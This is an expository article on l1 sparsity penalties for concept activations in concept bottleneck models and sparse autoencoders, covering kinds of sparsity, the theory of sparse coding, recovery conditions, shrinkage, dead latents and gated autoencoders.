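# Sparsity penalties on concept activations: l1 regularisation and the number of concepts a person must inspect

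## Concepts, activations and what it means for few to be active

A sparsity penalty on concept activations is a term in a model's training objective that encourages the model to describe each input with only a few concepts. A concept is a property of the input that a unit or direction in the model represents, such as "red wing" in a photograph of a bird, "bone spur" in an x-ray or "Arabic script" in a web page. For every input, the model assigns each concept a number, called the concept activation. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes this number as the existence or strength of the concept in the input. An activation of zero means that the model does not use the concept for that input.

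A concept is active on an input when its activation is not zero. Some models never produce an exact zero, because their last step is a sigmoid, a function whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1. For these models, researchers pick a threshold and count the concepts whose activations are above it. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) does this for a family of image classifiers. Two papers that use different thresholds can therefore report different counts for the same model.

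Researchers penalise activations mainly in two kinds of system, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders. They differ in where the concepts come from.

### Concepts that people name in advance

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write this as f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into k concept values and f turns those values into an answer. Their x-ray model predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from an image of a knee and used them to grade arthritis. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can therefore overwrite that value and see which grade results. Their bird task used 112 yes-or-no attributes, describing features such as wing colour and beak shape, to distinguish 200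 species. Any loss of accuracy was small. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and did slightly better than the ordinary network on the x-rays.

The λ in Koh and colleagues' training objective weights how closely the concept values match human labels and is unrelated to sparsity. With ten concepts, nobody needed a shorter list. The need arose when researchers stopped labelling concepts by hand. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one well-known method, which takes its concepts from a language model and uses the vision-language model CLIP to score how well each concept's wording matches the image. Panousis and Marcos point out that such concept sets typically run into the thousands, and a person cannot check thousands of numbers behind one prediction.

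Some newer bottleneck models also don't have their concepts named in advance. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small modules to the layers of a language model. The modules learn concept dimensions under a task loss, an l1 penalty and several other terms. The researchers name the dimensions only afterwards, from the phrases that activate them.

### Concepts learned from a model's own activations

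It would be simpler to skip all this and read the neurons of an ordinary network one by one. That mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. (A monosemantic unit responds to one recognisable concept only.)

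A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, which fits two concepts into one number. Each concept is 0 or 1, and the number stored is their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first concept is present; if h is −1, the second is. The only error comes when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each concept is present independently with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs, which is a quarter of them at p = 0.5 but one in ten thousand at p = 0.01. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that trained networks also use superposition when concepts are rare. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions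 for five concepts. When the concepts were nearly always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular concept directions, each aligned with one neuron, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, and as Shi and colleagues note, rotating them back recovers both concepts completely.

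A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the directions concepts lie on, even if those directions overlap. It approximates a vector x of another model's internal activations as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its own activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) defines these activations as c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the reconstruction as x̂ = Mᵀc. Each row of M is one direction. The learned units are called latents, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary.

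Dictionaries are usually much larger than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron whose activity most closely matches this latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

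A sparse autoencoder learns its concepts without supervision, whereas people specify the concepts in a classic bottleneck model. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the mathematics is otherwise much the same. Both systems learn a dictionary of directions and assign each input a nonnegative coefficient for each direction.

### What the objective rewards

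The sparsity penalty also takes the same form in both. With activations a₁ to aₘ on an input, training minimises

loss = fit + λ (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

averaged over the training data. In a bottleneck model, "fit" is the task loss, which is low when the answers are right. In a sparse autoencoder it is the squared distance between x and x̂, which is low when the reconstruction is close. This part of the loss rewards accuracy and puts no limit on how many concepts take part. The sum of absolute activations is the l1 penalty. It rewards weak activations, and on its own it would be lowest with every concept at zero. The absolute values matter in models such as that of Ranjbar and colleagues, where activations can be negative.

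With a penalty multiplier of λ, raising an activation by a small amount lowers the total loss only if it improves the fit by more than λ times that amount. If a concept never improves the fit that much, its activation ends at exactly zero, which is a distinctive property of the l1 norm.

An autoencoder could halve the l1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction.

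λ is also not a number of concepts, and nothing in the formula fixes how many stay active. Researchers who want a particular count have to search for the λ that produces it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a search, with a target of 64 active latents per input. For one type of autoencoder it ended at a coefficient of 1 on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and above 20 on Gemma-2-9B.

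### Three kinds of sparsity in one table

Here is an invented bottleneck model with six concepts and four photographs. The bottom row holds the weights that connect the concepts to one of the model's possible answers, "duck".

| | feathers | red wing | webbed feet | hooked beak | striped crown | white belly | active concepts | sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
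| Photo 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Photo 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Photo 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Photos where active | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Weight for "duck" | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | |

Sparsity along a row is per-input sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active on any one input. The number of active concepts on an input is its L0, which researchers usually average over a dataset; here the average is 2.25 out of six. A person inspecting one prediction cares about L0, but the l1 penalty measures the sum of the activations' absolute values, which is smaller for photo 4 than for photo 1 even though photo 4 has more active concepts.

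In sparse autoencoders, the active fraction is far smaller. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes dictionaries of 32,768 latents with 64 active on each input. That is only about 0.2% of the dictionary, but a person would still have 64 latents to inspect for each input.

Per-concept sparsity means that a given concept is active on few inputs, which you can see by reading down its column. "Red wing" is sparse in this sense because it is active on one photograph in four. "Feathers" is active on every photograph, so it is not sparse, even though every photograph has a short list of active concepts. It takes up a line in each description but doesn't help tell the photographs apart.

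The older literature calls these two properties population sparsity and lifetime sparsity. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) defines the first as each sample having few features and the second as each feature describing few samples. If both are measured by counting nonzero cells, their averages must agree, because the row counts and the column counts include the same nine cells. However, those cells can be spread over the concepts in different ways. For this reason, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) treats lifetime sparsity as a separate constraint. Its basic sparsity rule left every learned filter contributing to every image, so a further rule keeps only each filter's strongest responses across a batch of images and sets the others to zero.

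Average sparsity per concept and average sparsity per input can also differ when the score measures the shape of the activations instead of counting zeros. Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, fitted large sparse dictionaries to photographs and to recorded speech. The image models were sparser per concept and the speech models were sparser per input, so whether one model is "sparser" than another can depend on which average is used.

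Weight sparsity means that few nonzero weights connect concepts to outputs. In the bottom row of the table, five of the six weights for "duck" are nonzero, so the weights are dense although the activations above them are sparse. If a penalty removed every weight except the one for webbed feet, the activations would not change, but a person checking the answer "duck" would have only one concept to consider on any photograph. The label-free method in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this kind of sparsity, fitting a sparse linear layer on top of its concept activations. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) argues that weight sparsity is too coarse for interpretation, since a zero weight turns a concept off for a whole class, or for all images, regardless of what a particular image contains. It proposes choosing concepts for each image instead.

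### Three claims for the penalty

People who penalise activations expect up to three benefits. First, a description with few active concepts should match the world's structure more closely, because most things are absent from most scenes. Bricken and colleagues appeal to a similar long-standing hypothesis, that many natural hidden variables are sparse. Second, a model that has fewer concepts to draw on for each input should fit less noise and so be more accurate on new data. Third, the description should be easier to read because it is shorter.

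In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found it necessary to separate four outcomes: recovering the true structure, having a meaningful description, reflecting what the model computes, and being useful for a task. They note that the definitions do not guarantee that these outcomes agree. The outcomes are easy to confuse, and a good result on one is not evidence for the others.

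In practice, sparsity, accuracy and a true explanation often do not occur together. Rocchi and colleagues observe that small changes in the sparsity setting or the dictionary size can give a sparse autoencoder a very different set of concepts with about the same reconstruction error. These sets are unlikely to all reflect the structure of the world, so a short list and a good fit do not show that the concepts are true. *Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity* (2019) cites work linking sparsity to better image classification, but its own autoencoders classified worse once the sparsity constraint became too strong. Panousis and Marcos show that a bottleneck model can be sparse and accurate while the concepts it activates are absent from the image. For example, "hooked beak" may help to separate two species in the training data even when it is activated for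 a bird with a straight beak, so the model can give the right answer with a false explanation.

A neuron can be hard to interpret even when it is the only one active. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and they still could not interpret the neurons cleanly. They explain this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common concepts, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron turns on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

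## Why a few active concepts are expected to match abstract structure

The idea that a short list of concepts should match the structure of the world is older than sparse autoencoders. It came from vision research, and people have since added an argument from language and another from geometry.

### Many possible causes, few present at once

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge or bar at a particular position, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether favouring sparse descriptions is enough to produce responses like these. They described a small patch of a photograph as a sum of learned patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. As in a sparse autoencoder, training minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. They tried three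 penalties, including l1, and all gave similar results.

The training data were 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The great majority of the 192 learned patterns were small edges and stripes, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the stimuli that simple cells respond to. Principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble anything known from the cortex.

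Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, suggest why looking for sparse components works. A picture with millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions, although the number of things that could have been there is enormous. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Each input has few causes, out of a large set of possible ones.
2. The input is roughly the sum of what its causes contribute.
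3. The causes vary separately, so that each one often occurs without any particular other.

If all of this holds, the shortest accurate description of an input is a list of its causes, so a model that minimises both error and activity should learn those causes.

Olshausen and Field checked this on artificial images they had built from known parts, with only a few parts strongly active in each image. The algorithm recovered the parts, even when they were overlapping striped patches. The true parts of photographs are unknown, so the evidence there is the resemblance to simple cells. This resemblance supports the argument for edges but provides little support for it for concepts as abstract as "bone spur" or "academic citation". Whole objects also don't add together as stripes do, because a near object hides whatever is behind it. Olshausen and Field left open whether the approach extends to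 later stages of the visual pathway, where responses are highly nonlinear.

Sparsity alone also cannot make a unit meaningful. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, considers a code that represents each item by a random subset of units. Such a code can be as sparse as one whose units stand for real properties, but similar items need not share any units, and no unit means anything. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly argue that, in sparse autoencoders, a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and few active latents may be necessary for concepts that people can understand but do not guarantee them.

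The usual reply is that, besides satisfying the penalty, the model must reconstruct its input by adding up fixed directions, which a random code would generally fail to do. This reply is fair, but it depends on the second premise, that inputs are roughly sums of their causes. If they are not, accurate reconstruction is no longer evidence that the model has found those causes.

### Few concepts in each sentence

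In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposes that a very large vector h holds everything an agent currently represents. An attention mechanism picks a few elements of h to form a small vector c, which is the content of one conscious thought. Training should shape h so that these small selections support useful predictions. For example, it can be easy to predict whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table, even when it is very hard to predict where each block will land. The paper reports no experiments.

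Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, restate the idea in terms of probability, claiming that the joint distribution of high-level concepts is a sparse factor graph. A factor graph links variables to factors, each representing a dependency among the variables it involves. In a sparse graph, each factor involves only a few variables. As evidence, they note that a sentence such as "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" relates very few concepts yet makes a strong prediction. By contrast, it is very difficult to find a rule that predicts one pixel from three others, because a pixel's value depends on much of the rest of the image.

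This claim is about how many variables take part in each dependency, whereas per-input sparsity is about how many variables are nonzero on one input. Either can hold without the other. Suppose a thousand towns lie along a road and the temperature in each depends directly only on the temperatures in neighbouring towns. Every dependency involves two variables, yet nearly all thousand temperatures are nonzero every day. Now suppose exactly one of a thousand switches is on at any time. Only one variable is nonzero, but to infer that a particular switch is on, you need to know that the other 999 are off.

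To get from few concepts per dependency to few active concepts per input, we also have to assume that most concepts are absent from most inputs, that the model records absence as zero, and that dependencies among absent concepts can be ignored. The rule about dropped balls, for example, then has no role in a scene without a ball. But these assumptions largely repeat the first premise of the sparse coding argument, so the factor graph gives them no independent support. The number of active concepts also depends on how much of the scene the model has to describe. Describing a photograph of a busy street might take a hundred short sentences, each relating three or four concepts, and all of those concepts are present at once.

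A concept bottleneck model answers one question about each input, so its concepts seem to resemble the small vector c. This makes the argument more relevant to bottleneck models than to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in a layer, which is closer to h, and Bengio mentions sparsity in h only in passing, as a way to imitate biology.

Research on human concepts has a similar gap. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016) presents a model that arranges objects in a graph and lowers the graph's score for each edge. Given 33 animals and 102 of their features, it found a structure similar to that of an earlier model whose designers had supplied trees, rings and other forms in advance. The new model could also predict people's judgements about which objects share a new property. This is good evidence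 that a preference for sparse graphs can produce human-like organisation. However, the model penalises edges between objects and doesn't limit how many features each object has. A mammal can have lungs, a large brain, a spinal cord, warm blood and teeth all at once.

Lake and colleagues also report a case in which the sparsest answer is wrong. They generated data from a simple chain of objects, and in ten runs the model never recovered the chain exactly. It merged the last two objects at each end, because the merged structure had fewer edges and scored better than the true chain.

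The l1 penalty is also in tension with the factor graph. Földiák and Endres explain that the penalty's sum of absolute values corresponds to a prior belief that the activations are independent. Goyal and Bengio reject independence for high-level concepts. They want the representation to keep relationships such as the strong one between "table" and "chair".

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, offers a partial defence. He derives conditions that an optimal l1 dictionary must satisfy. Even strongly correlated concepts can meet them if, across the cases where any one of them is off, the others still range from their lowest to their highest values. Tables and chairs, for example, meet the conditions because rooms with a table and no chair, and rooms with a chair and no table, are common enough.

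### Why sparsity singles out particular directions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a geometric argument for why a model should learn the concepts' own directions and not mixtures of them. Suppose a model reconstructs an input as x̂ = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds the activations. For any rotation R, the directions DRᵀ with the activations Rz give the same reconstruction, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish the concepts' own directions from a rotated set. Penalising the squares of the activations doesn't help, because a rotation changes the sum of their absolute values but not the sum of their squares.

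The table uses two concepts with perpendicular directions, each either absent (0) or present (1). It compares the l1 norm of each possible input along the concepts' own axes with its l1 norm along axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | Own axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept, (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| First only, (1,0) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Second only, (0,1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both, (1,1) | 2 | 1.41 |

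On the turned axes, the input (1,0) needs two activations of magnitude about 0.71, totalling 1.41. The turned axes give a smaller total only when both concepts are present. If each concept is present independently with probability p, the average total is 2p on the concepts' own axes and 1.41(2p − p²) on the turned ones, so the concepts' own axes give the lower average when p is below about 0.59. Smaller turns never give a lower average than the better of these two options. The l1 penalty is therefore lowest on the concepts' own axes when the concepts rarely occur together.

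Whether an l1 penalty favours particular axes depends on the shape of the data. Suppose two activations follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. Each has an average absolute value of about 0.80, so together they average about 1.60 whichever way the axes point. The penalty therefore favours no axes, and more data or a stronger penalty doesn't change that. Olshausen and Field draw a related contrast between data that form a Gaussian cloud, which suit principal components analysis, and natural images, which they give reasons to think are extremely non-Gaussian.

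### What the recovery theorems assume

Theorems make this intuition precise by giving conditions under which a sparse description is the right one. The classical results assume that x = Dz exactly, that D is known, that few entries of z are nonzero, and that the directions are incoherent, meaning that no two overlap much. Zhao gives the condition as kμ being small enough, where k is the number of active entries and μ is the largest overlap between two unit-length directions. A few wrong directions then cannot combine to approximate a right one, and minimising the l1 norm finds the concepts that are actually active.

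A related condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, an exact description with m active concepts is the only one with m or fewer. Since any d + 1 directions in a d-dimensional space are linearly dependent, the condition can cover at most d/2 active concepts, or one concept in two dimensions. If a third direction is added halfway between the two in the table, the input (1,1) can be described exactly by both original concepts at strength 1 or by the new one alone at 1.41.

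A sparse autoencoder has to learn D, which is harder than starting with a known D but may still be possible in principle. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) finds that, given enough random samples, data built from sparse codes typically determine both the codes and the directions, apart from their order and scale. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites estimates that roughly r log r samples are enough for r directions with on the order of √r active per sample. These results do not cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result for such dictionaries, provided that no data point contains more than a fixed number of concepts.

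All of these theorems start from data that really are sparse sums of some true set of directions. For the activations of a language model, this is the very thing in question. The other assumptions are also shakier once the dictionary is learned:

- **Incoherence.** The l1 penalty can reward overlapping directions. In the example above, the extra direction lowers the cost of (1,1) from 2 to 1.41, although it overlaps heavily with both original concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, add that autoencoders which only allow positive activations often learn pairs of opposite directions, which is as coherent as directions can be.
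- **Exact minimisation.** The theorems concern the best sparse code for each input. An autoencoder computes its code in a single, nearly linear step, which may be too simple to find it.
- **Enough sparsity.** *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in the extreme where an input almost never has more than one concept. It also requires that no two true directions meet at an acute angle, which limits the number of concepts to twice the number of dimensions. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five concepts in two dimensions, already breaks this rule.

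Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine which concepts are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different concepts on some of the same inputs.

The best reply to these worries, from the same work, is that the classical conditions require far more than necessary because they cover every possible combination of active concepts. It is enough that the combinations that actually occur are distinct, the reconstruction is good, the data are dense, and each concept appears alongside varied others. The work reports that dictionaries learned in practice approximately meet the distinctness condition, and that its modified autoencoders are more stable than the standard kind. But stability here means that two training runs find nearly the same concepts. Disagreement would show that at least one run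 had missed the true concepts, but both runs can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't show that either found them.

### Concepts that break the assumptions

Some concepts are present on most inputs. Suppose each of the two concepts in the table occurs on 80% of inputs. The average penalty is then 1.60 on the concepts' own axes and 1.36 on the turned ones, so the mixtures now have the lower penalty. One solution is to represent the absence of each concept instead of its presence. Földiák and Endres observe that a code with more than half of its units active always becomes sparser if active and inactive swap roles. If a constant term represents the usual case, in which both concepts are present, each absence is a rare event, and the average penalty is again lower on the concepts' own axes, at 0.40 against 0.51.

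Concepts that are present about half the time are harder to recover. With a constant term midway between the four inputs, the l1 penalty is lower on the turned axes (0.71) than on the concepts' own axes (1.00). Most sparse autoencoders forbid negative activations, which reverses this result by raising the penalty on the turned axes to 1.41. The concepts' rarity then matters little. If two concepts always occur together, none of these changes can separate them.

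Hierarchies violate the premise that causes vary separately, since every duck is a bird. With perpendicular directions for "bird" and "duck", each duck incurs a penalty of 2, whereas a single merged direction reduces it to 1.41. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no concept is active only when another one is. Such a dictionary cannot contain both "bird" and "duck" in their ordinary senses, which distorts the concepts it does learn. Dorrell argues that an autoencoder's failure to find a hierarchy is not evidence that the network lacks one, because the penalty would have broken up any hierarchy anyway.

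Other concepts vary continuously. Hue forms a ring, and a model could represent it with two activations, the cosine and sine of an angle. Averaged over all hues, their l1 norm is 1.27 for every rotation of the axes, just as the average penalty doesn't depend on rotation in the Gaussian case. But adding directions lowers the penalty. With twelve directions evenly spaced around the ring, every hue can be represented with an l1 norm of at most 1.04. This splits one continuous variable into twelve separate concepts, and Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows, the splitting continues until every direction found in the data has its own concept.

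Nelson and colleagues accept this picture. They describe an autoencoder as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and argue that under their conditions different training runs will find the same patches. But a person reading the twelve latents would still have to work out that they all represent hue.

The last difficulty is that a language model has to keep track of far more by the end of a story than at the first word. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training objective doesn't account for this. The objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, which corresponds to a prior that the concepts at each position are independent of those at every other position, and that the number of concepts follows the same distribution throughout the text.

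They then measured the activations of two language models on ordinary text. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent quantities are needed to describe the activations, rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have no such trend. Each token's activations also depended on earlier tokens, and the preceding 500 could account for up to 80% of their variance.

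They also prove that if the number of active latents has a fixed limit no larger than a curved surface's local dimension, and the reconstruction is good, some neighbouring points on the surface must receive different sets of active latents. Two nearly identical states of the model can then have different lists of concepts.

How serious this problem is depends on the type of sparsity. The result about neighbouring points assumes a fixed number of active latents, and an l1 penalty doesn't fix that number. More latents can become active late in a text if they improve the reconstruction enough, although the penalty for each is the same as at the start. Intrinsic dimension is also only a proxy for the number of concepts. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because any penalty that treats tokens separately makes it.

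Lubana and colleagues respond by narrowing the claim. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts part of each activation from the earlier context and requires sparsity only of the rest, so the predictable part can be dense. In their tests, the method followed the events of a story and correctly parsed garden-path sentences, whose openings mislead readers about the grammar. Standard sparse autoencoders did much worse. On this view, a short list of active concepts can describe what has just changed, but the background built up over the text needs a different kind of description.

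## How an l1 penalty switches concepts off, and what has replaced it

Penalising L0, the number of active concepts, would be the most direct way to shorten the list, but gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot minimise it. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Lowering an activation from 0.8 to 0.7, or from 0.02 to 0.01, leaves the count unchanged. The count jumps when an activation reaches or leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope to follow. Trying every combination is also impractical, since a hundred concepts have about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

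The sum of absolute activations does have a slope, which is the same at 0.01 as at 3. The best-known use of a sum of absolute values in place of the count comes from statistics, where Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, fitted linear models while limiting the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. Statisticians already used subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection keeps some predictors and drops the rest, which gives readable models, but a small change in the data can change which ones it keeps. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients and is more stable, but it sets none to zero. His method, the lasso, shrinks some coefficients and sets others to exactly zero. On data from men about to have prostate surgery, it kept three of eight predictors, the same three that subset selection chose.

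Tibshirani's lasso fits one set of coefficients to a whole dataset, so it produces weight sparsity. It can produce per-input sparsity if the dictionary's directions are the predictors, one input's activations are the coefficients, and the problem is solved separately for each input.

### The soft threshold

Take a single concept with a direction of length 1, and let a be the activation that would reconstruct the input best if there were no penalty. Using z instead of a adds (z − a)² to the squared error. With the error halved to simplify the algebra, the best z minimises

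½(z − a)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this expression is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. That solution is positive only if a is greater than λ. For negative z, the same steps give z = a + λ, which requires a to be below −λ. If a lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises on both sides of zero, so the best z is exactly zero. All three cases fit in one formula, called the soft threshold:

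z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

The table shows its effect on four activations with λ = 0.5, alongside the effects of a squared penalty λz² and a rule that keeps the two largest activations.

| No penalty | l1 penalty | Squared penalty | Keep the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The squared penalty has a slope of 2λz, which shrinks to zero as z does. The solution is z = a/(1 + 2λ), here half of a, so the penalty makes every activation smaller but switches none off.

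The soft threshold is exact when the directions are perpendicular, because each activation can then be optimised separately. A sparse autoencoder's directions overlap, and its encoder computes the activations directly rather than solving a minimisation problem for each input. During training, the l1 penalty changes the encoder's weights and biases until the values computed for weak concepts fall below zero, and ReLU then sets those values to zero.

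### Shrinkage

In the table, the l1 penalty lowers the 3 to 2.5 and the 1 to 0.5, although both concepts stay active. This effect, called shrinkage, subtracts the same amount from every surviving activation, which is a sixth of the strongest but half of the next. It does not shorten the list of active concepts. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same pattern for sparse autoencoders, where the learned activation is lower than the true one by a constant and concepts weaker than that constant become inactive.

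Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage as the number an autoencoder's reconstructions must be divided by to best fit the originals. A score of 1 means no overall shrinkage. Standard autoencoders on a one-layer language model scored below 1, and stronger penalties lowered the score further. The researchers found the same pattern on a larger model, Pythia-2.8B.

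To scale the activations back up after training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained autoencoder's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but the reconstructions remained much worse than those of their gated design, described below. They infer that the penalty had also made the learned directions worse. They acknowledge that part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Standard autoencoders leave many latents weakly active, and deleting these after training might lower the count with little harm to the reconstructions.

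### Longer directions, smaller activations

If the lengths of the directions are not fixed, training can lower the l1 penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the activations to match. This also undoes the sparsity. For a direction of length L, the penalty per unit of contribution is λ/L, so increasing L from 1 to 10 lowers the soft threshold on the contribution from 0.5 to 0.05. All four concepts in the table would then be active.

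The usual remedy is to keep every direction's length at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative: multiply each activation by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty. An activation of 0.3 on a direction of length 10 then counts as 3. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used this version for its l1 autoencoders trained on GPT-4. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers to record which convention they use, since it changes the scale of the activations.

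A bottleneck model has the same loophole if nothing limits its output weights. Halving the activations and doubling the weights leaves every answer unchanged.

### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it is zero on every input. ReLU is flat below zero, so once a latent's value before the ReLU is negative on all the training data, no gradient reaches it and it can't recover. In practice, researchers call a latent dead once it has stayed at zero for a set number of tokens or examples. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses 10 million tokens, while *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 256,000 examples. Dead latents reduce the number of usable latents in the dictionary, but they don't shorten the list of active latents for any input.

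Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new starting weights. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead raised λ gradually over the first 5% of training for its GPT-4 autoencoders, which gave latents time to become useful before the full penalty applied. The paper's comparison autoencoders, including those with an l1 penalty, generally had no more dead latents than its TopK autoencoders, so dead latents are not a decisive reason to abandon l1.

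### Choosing λ

Tibshirani chose the strength of the penalty by fivefold cross-validation. For each candidate strength, he fitted the model on four fifths of the data, measured its error on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. He then picked the strength with the lowest average error. With 15 candidate strengths, this took 75 fits.

Cross-validation on reconstruction error doesn't help much in choosing λ for a sparse autoencoder. More active latents usually mean a better reconstruction, so the method would tend to select the weakest penalty. Researchers therefore train autoencoders with several values of λ and compare the results. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six values from 0.012 to 0.060. For bottleneck models, Panousis and Marcos searched between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. Comparing these ranges reveals little about which system is sparser,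 because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rest of the loss.

### Separating the switch from the strength

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder determines both which latents are active and how strong each one is. Only the first of these needs a sparsity penalty. The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates them in order to repair shrinkage:

1. A gate computes a score for each latent and switches the latent on if the score is above zero.
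2. A second calculation estimates the latent's strength, which matters only if the gate is on.
3. The l1 penalty applies to the positive gate scores and leaves the strengths alone.

The on-off step has no slope, so reconstruction error cannot train the gate through it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by adding a second reconstruction, built directly from the positive gate scores, and training the gate to reduce that reconstruction's error too. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the dictionary so that the penalised scores cannot distort the real dictionary. The gate shares its weights with the calculation that sets each latent's strength, apart from a scale and an offset for each latent.

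Training a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation per step than training a standard one, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. At many of the sites they tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated version still needed half as many active latents for the same quality of reconstruction.

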